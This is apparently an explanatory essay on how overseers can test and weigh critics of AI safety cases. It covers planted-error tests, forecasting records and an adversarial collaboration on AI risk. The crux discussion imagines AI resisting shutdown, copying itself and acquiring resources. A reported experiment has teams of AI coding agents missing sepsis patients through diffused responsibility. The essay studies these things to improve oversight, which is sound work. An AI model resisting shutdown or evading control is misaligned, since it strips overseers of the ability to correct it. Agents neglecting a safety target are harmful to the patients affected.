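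An overseer can test critics by giving them a mix of clean work and work with planted errors, without telling them which is which. A critic who objects to nearly everything, like Critic A earlier, would look excellent if tested only on flawed work.

The beginners who used an online checklist to review clinical trials classified more items correctly than the journals' usual reviewers, but *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports that they were better at catching inadequate reporting than at passing adequate reporting. A test that used only bad manuscripts would have hidden this weakness, which is why a test of critics needs to include sound work too.

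False-alarm rates can also depend heavily on the type of objection. Zubeldia and colleagues examined objections that leading AI systems raised to clean papers. They judged 30% of the mathematical objections clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, but only 3% of the general objections. An overseer who knew only a critic's overall false-alarm rate would trust its mathematical objections too much and its other objections too little.

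Critics should take the test with the instructions and tools they will use in real reviews. Zubeldia and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code review astrophysics papers with planted errors. With the same model and tools, it caught 29% of the errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report and 61% when given detailed instructions. Even with the detailed instructions, it never looked up a cited paper, although it could have. The team's own system, which has to read the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors, compared with Claude Code's 27%. This requirement gave no clear advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to have learned the literature better.

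The main burden is labour. For *To Err Is Human*, the researchers had to check every flagged problem by hand and plant errors in 15 other papers. Language models can now do much of the planting and marking, but people still need to check samples of the models' work. Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check the marking for only one paper.

An overseer should not simply keep the critic with the highest score, since critics find different errors. In Litvak's test, a commercial tool called Refine.ink found the most errors that no other system caught, although it was expensive per error caught. A critic with an ordinary score may therefore be worth keeping if it finds errors that others miss.

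### Asking how much an objection matters

Chan's request that critics mark which flaws are fatal takes almost no extra work. An overseer can check those marks by also asking critics for three estimates of the probability that the developer's claim is true: one before reading the evidence, one after reading it but before looking for flaws, and one after the critique.

Suppose a critic gives 50%, 80% and 50%, and marks one flaw as fatal. These answers are consistent, because a fatal flaw should return the critic to their first estimate. If the last answer were 10%, the critic would be saying the developer's claim is probably false, and the overseer should ask what evidence supports that. If it were 75%, the flaw probably wouldn't be fatal.

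An overseer can also use the probabilities to apply a criticism without adopting the critic's starting opinion. The critic's drop from 80% to 50% takes the odds from 4:1 to 1:1, so the critic thinks the flaws cut the odds to a quarter. An overseer who was 90% confident after reading the same evidence had odds of 9:1. A quarter of that is 2.25:1, or a probability of about 69%. This assumes that the overseer and the critic initially gave the evidence the same weight.

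A single probability may not show how little a critic knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Someone who reports only 1/6 leaves out the upper figure, which may matter more to a person who badly wants to avoid stars.

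A very wide range of probabilities may not help an overseer decide whether to release a system. Asking critics for their lowest and highest plausible probabilities and a best estimate, as the IDEA protocol does, records their uncertainty and still provides a number to score.

Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, recommend that journals collect numerical judgements of this kind. They argue that editors can't reliably pick the best reviewers by status or publications, so journals should ask a varied group, let its members discuss the work anonymously and leave disagreements visible to the editor. They admit that scores can look more precise than they are, and that nobody has tested whether the benefits seen elsewhere would carry over to peer review.

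### How long must a forecasting record be?

An overseer should keep each critic's forecasting record separate from their record of finding flaws. The overseer can use the flaw-finding record to help decide whose objections to investigate, and the forecasting record to help decide how much weight to give someone's probabilities. A combined score would be less useful for both decisions, because a critic who is excellent at finding flaws but bad at forecasting could get the same score as one who is average at both.

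It takes a surprisingly long record to tell two forecasters apart. Suppose two critics give probabilities f and g to the same event, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between their squared gaps is:

(f − o)² − (g − o)² = (f − g) × (f + g − 2o)

This difference depends partly on luck, because the outcome does. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that luck gives the difference a standard deviation of at most the distance between the two critics' probabilities, f and g. For critics who typically disagree by 20 percentage points, that limit is about 0.2.

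Averaging over N questions divides the standard deviation by √N, which gives the standard error of the gap between their mean Brier scores. Suppose one critic averages 0.20 and the other 0.23. For this gap of 0.03 to equal two standard errors:

2 × 0.2 ÷ √N = 0.03, so N = (0.4 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 178

The overseer therefore needs about 178 questions with known answers. Even that many may not be enough, because if the true gap is exactly 0.03, the observed gap will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The last column gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

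| True gap in mean Brier score | Questions for two standard errors | Questions for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.05 | 64 | 125 |
| 0.03 | 178 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 3,136 |

A short record can therefore identify a very bad forecaster, but not the best of several good ones. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a contest for AI forecasters, similarly concludes that fifty rounds would easily separate a good forecaster from a random guesser, but that it would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to show a small difference from the market consensus.

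These calculations assume both critics answer the same questions. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), the choice of question explained 85% of the variation in seven language models' Brier scores, and the choice of model only 0.5%. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a standard error of 0.019 for expert forecasters' mean score over 157 questions. With that much variation, two critics who answered different questions would each need to answer about 500 before a gap of 0.03 between their mean scores reached two standard errors.

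Checking the answers takes fairly little time. According to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), a person with AI help typically took 6–12 minutes to settle a question, though some questions took up to 55 minutes. At the typical speed, 178 questions would take 18–36 hours, and the answers could be used to score every critic. Collecting enough questions is the bigger problem. A critic who reviews one system a month and makes five forecasts each time would need about three years to reach 178.

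A record of finding flaws is quicker to build than a forecasting record because nobody has to wait for events. Distinguishing a critic who catches 60% of planted errors from one who catches 70% takes about 180 such errors, but an AI critic can work through that many papers in a day.

The way an overseer rewards forecasts can also distort the forecasting record. MacKay describes leading a football forecasting contest with a few matches left and giving more cautious probabilities than he believed, to protect his lead. He warns that people just behind the leader have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate and hope to get lucky. Promising a job to whoever comes first would encourage both. It would be better to collect all forecasts before any outcome is known and pay people in proportion to their scores.

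### When outcomes arrive late or never

For many questions in AI safety, 178 outcomes won't be known in time to help overseers choose a critic. Overseers can instead use questions that are settled sooner, such as whether a test will give the same result with new prompts or whether another team will confirm a reported flaw within three months. These questions are useful only if people who judge them well also judge the slower questions well, which overseers would have to check using critics' records on both kinds.

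Overseers could also score the reasons people give. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) combines 60 scores for each forecaster's written explanations into one measure of quality, then checks that measure against the forecaster's accuracy. If such a measure works, an overseer could learn something about a critic's judgement as soon as the critic writes down their reasons. But features that correlate with accuracy in a forecasting tournament may not do so in a safety review, and critics who know what earns a high score can tailor their writing to it.

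A claim about human extinction may never be settled in a way that lets anyone score it. An overseer can still ask critics who disagree what they expect to see in the meantime, and which observations would change their minds.

### Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had failed to resolve the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

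The question in dispute was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant human extinction or a permanent collapse. Over eight weeks, participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and would change their estimates of this risk:

1. Participants read background material, gave their own estimates and debated them online.
2. Every two weeks, each sceptic had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and suggested cruxes.
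3. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of the most promising into questions, and participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each.
4. The organisers rewrote the best ones more carefully as four questions, which participants spent about an hour on each.

For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The organisers then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if it didn't. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will resist being shut down. If it does resist, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. On average, learning whether AI resists would change her estimate by 5.6 percentage points, which makes this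 a good crux for her.

The participants didn't find a crux that would settle much of the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to shrink a typical gap between a worried participant and a sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

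Their estimates didn't change much during the project either. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release, and only one cited something like an argument from the debate, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

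Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. In a survey at the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, although some participants thought the other group still misunderstood them. The median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

Part of the explanation is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise their estimate above 1%. The two groups would also respond to different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in making AI systems pursue the right goals, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

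Some striking events would hardly have mattered to either group. The median worried participant gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 20%. AI has since solved many open problems, but the worried participants had expected such news to leave their median at 20%, and the sceptics had expected it to put theirs at 0.12%.

Each group would also respond strongly if people it respected changed their minds. This helps predict what would persuade the group, but an overseer can't treat their change of mind as independent evidence about AI, because those people would need a reason for it.

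The project did more to locate the disagreement than to resolve it. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of AI doing severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years (40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics). But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. An overseer deciding on a safety measure for the next decade would therefore do better to ask both sides about the speed of change than about whether AI could ever be dangerous.

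Most of the cruxes will have answers in 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute says it is still unclear how much those answers should affect trust in either side's forecasts for 2100.

Collaborations that run new experiments may do better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveys researchers who had taken part in them. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. These answers are self-reported, and "complicated" often meant that both sides had learned when each theory worked. Such a collaboration could still be worth the effort for an overseer whose critics disagree about something a test can settle.

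### Giving someone responsibility for the result

Good criticism doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this in teams of AI agents. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't meet both targets.

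Teams of agents often missed more patients than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases, missing about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test. With two older models, teams missed almost the same number as single agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to fix this by giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review each other's work, or having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to focus on the safety of the whole program. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

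Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished program's safety and could change any part of the program. Averaged over five models, teams with a lead caught 26 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable across models. The lead alone had uneven results with two of the five.

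Diffusion of responsibility seems to explain much of the problem. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they noticed that it was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit. This share is less certain than the benefit itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the lead but only observed the behaviours.

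The results don't show that a safety lead improves judgement. The safety score counted only the share of sepsis cases caught, so a program that treated everyone would have got a perfect score, at great expense. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted teams to behave like a single agent, which isn't necessarily the best behaviour. They also tested only Anthropic's models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the lead and specification together only partly closed the gap for one model. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gap less well in that task.

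Human reviewers could each check one part of a safety case and assume that someone else is checking the whole. An overseer can guard against this by naming one person who must respond to every serious objection and has the authority to delay a release.

### What to do with critics who forecast badly

There is a good case for keeping critics who forecast badly. A fault is just as real when the person who found it forecasts worse than chance. An overseer who dismissed that person would lose their future findings, perhaps including some that nobody else would make.

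Forecasting tests could also silence useful dissent. Suppose 20 systems each have a 5% chance of a serious failure. One critic correctly puts the risk at 5% for each system, while another puts it at 0.1%. There is a 36% chance that no system fails, and if none does, the second critic gets the better Brier score. An overseer who kept only the better scorer would lose the critic who had judged the risk correctly. Critics who know that their jobs depend on their scores may also stay close to the consensus, as MacKay did when protecting his lead.

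It is best to separate finding faults from deciding what to do about them. Anyone should be able to report a fault, and the overseer can reward critics for confirmed faults and penalize them for false alarms, regardless of their forecasting records. Those records should count when the overseer weighs a critic's probabilities or chooses who will make the final decision. A bad forecaster can then still be heard about a fault, but has little influence over estimates of how often it will occur.

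The jobs of critic and decider can't be completely separate. When an objection is hard to check, the decider will have to rely partly on the critic's judgement. The decider also needs enough critique skill to follow the argument, and some of what a critic learns in weeks of testing won't fit into a report. Separation could also recreate the problem that Srinivasan and colleagues found. Critics might assume that the decider will deal with a fault, while the decider assumes that the critics would have insisted if it were serious. This would be less likely if, before release, the decider had to answer in writing every objection marked as fatal.

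Nobody seems to have compared separating critics from deciders with letting the critics also decide. The safety lead in Srinivasan's experiment both looked for faults and had the power to fix them, so its success is evidence for giving someone clear responsibility, not for separating the jobs. The strongest reason to separate them is that they require different skills, so a person chosen for one may be poor at the other. Who the decider works for also matters. METR can criticise Anthropic's safety case, but Anthropic decides whether to release its own models and has a financial interest in the decision.
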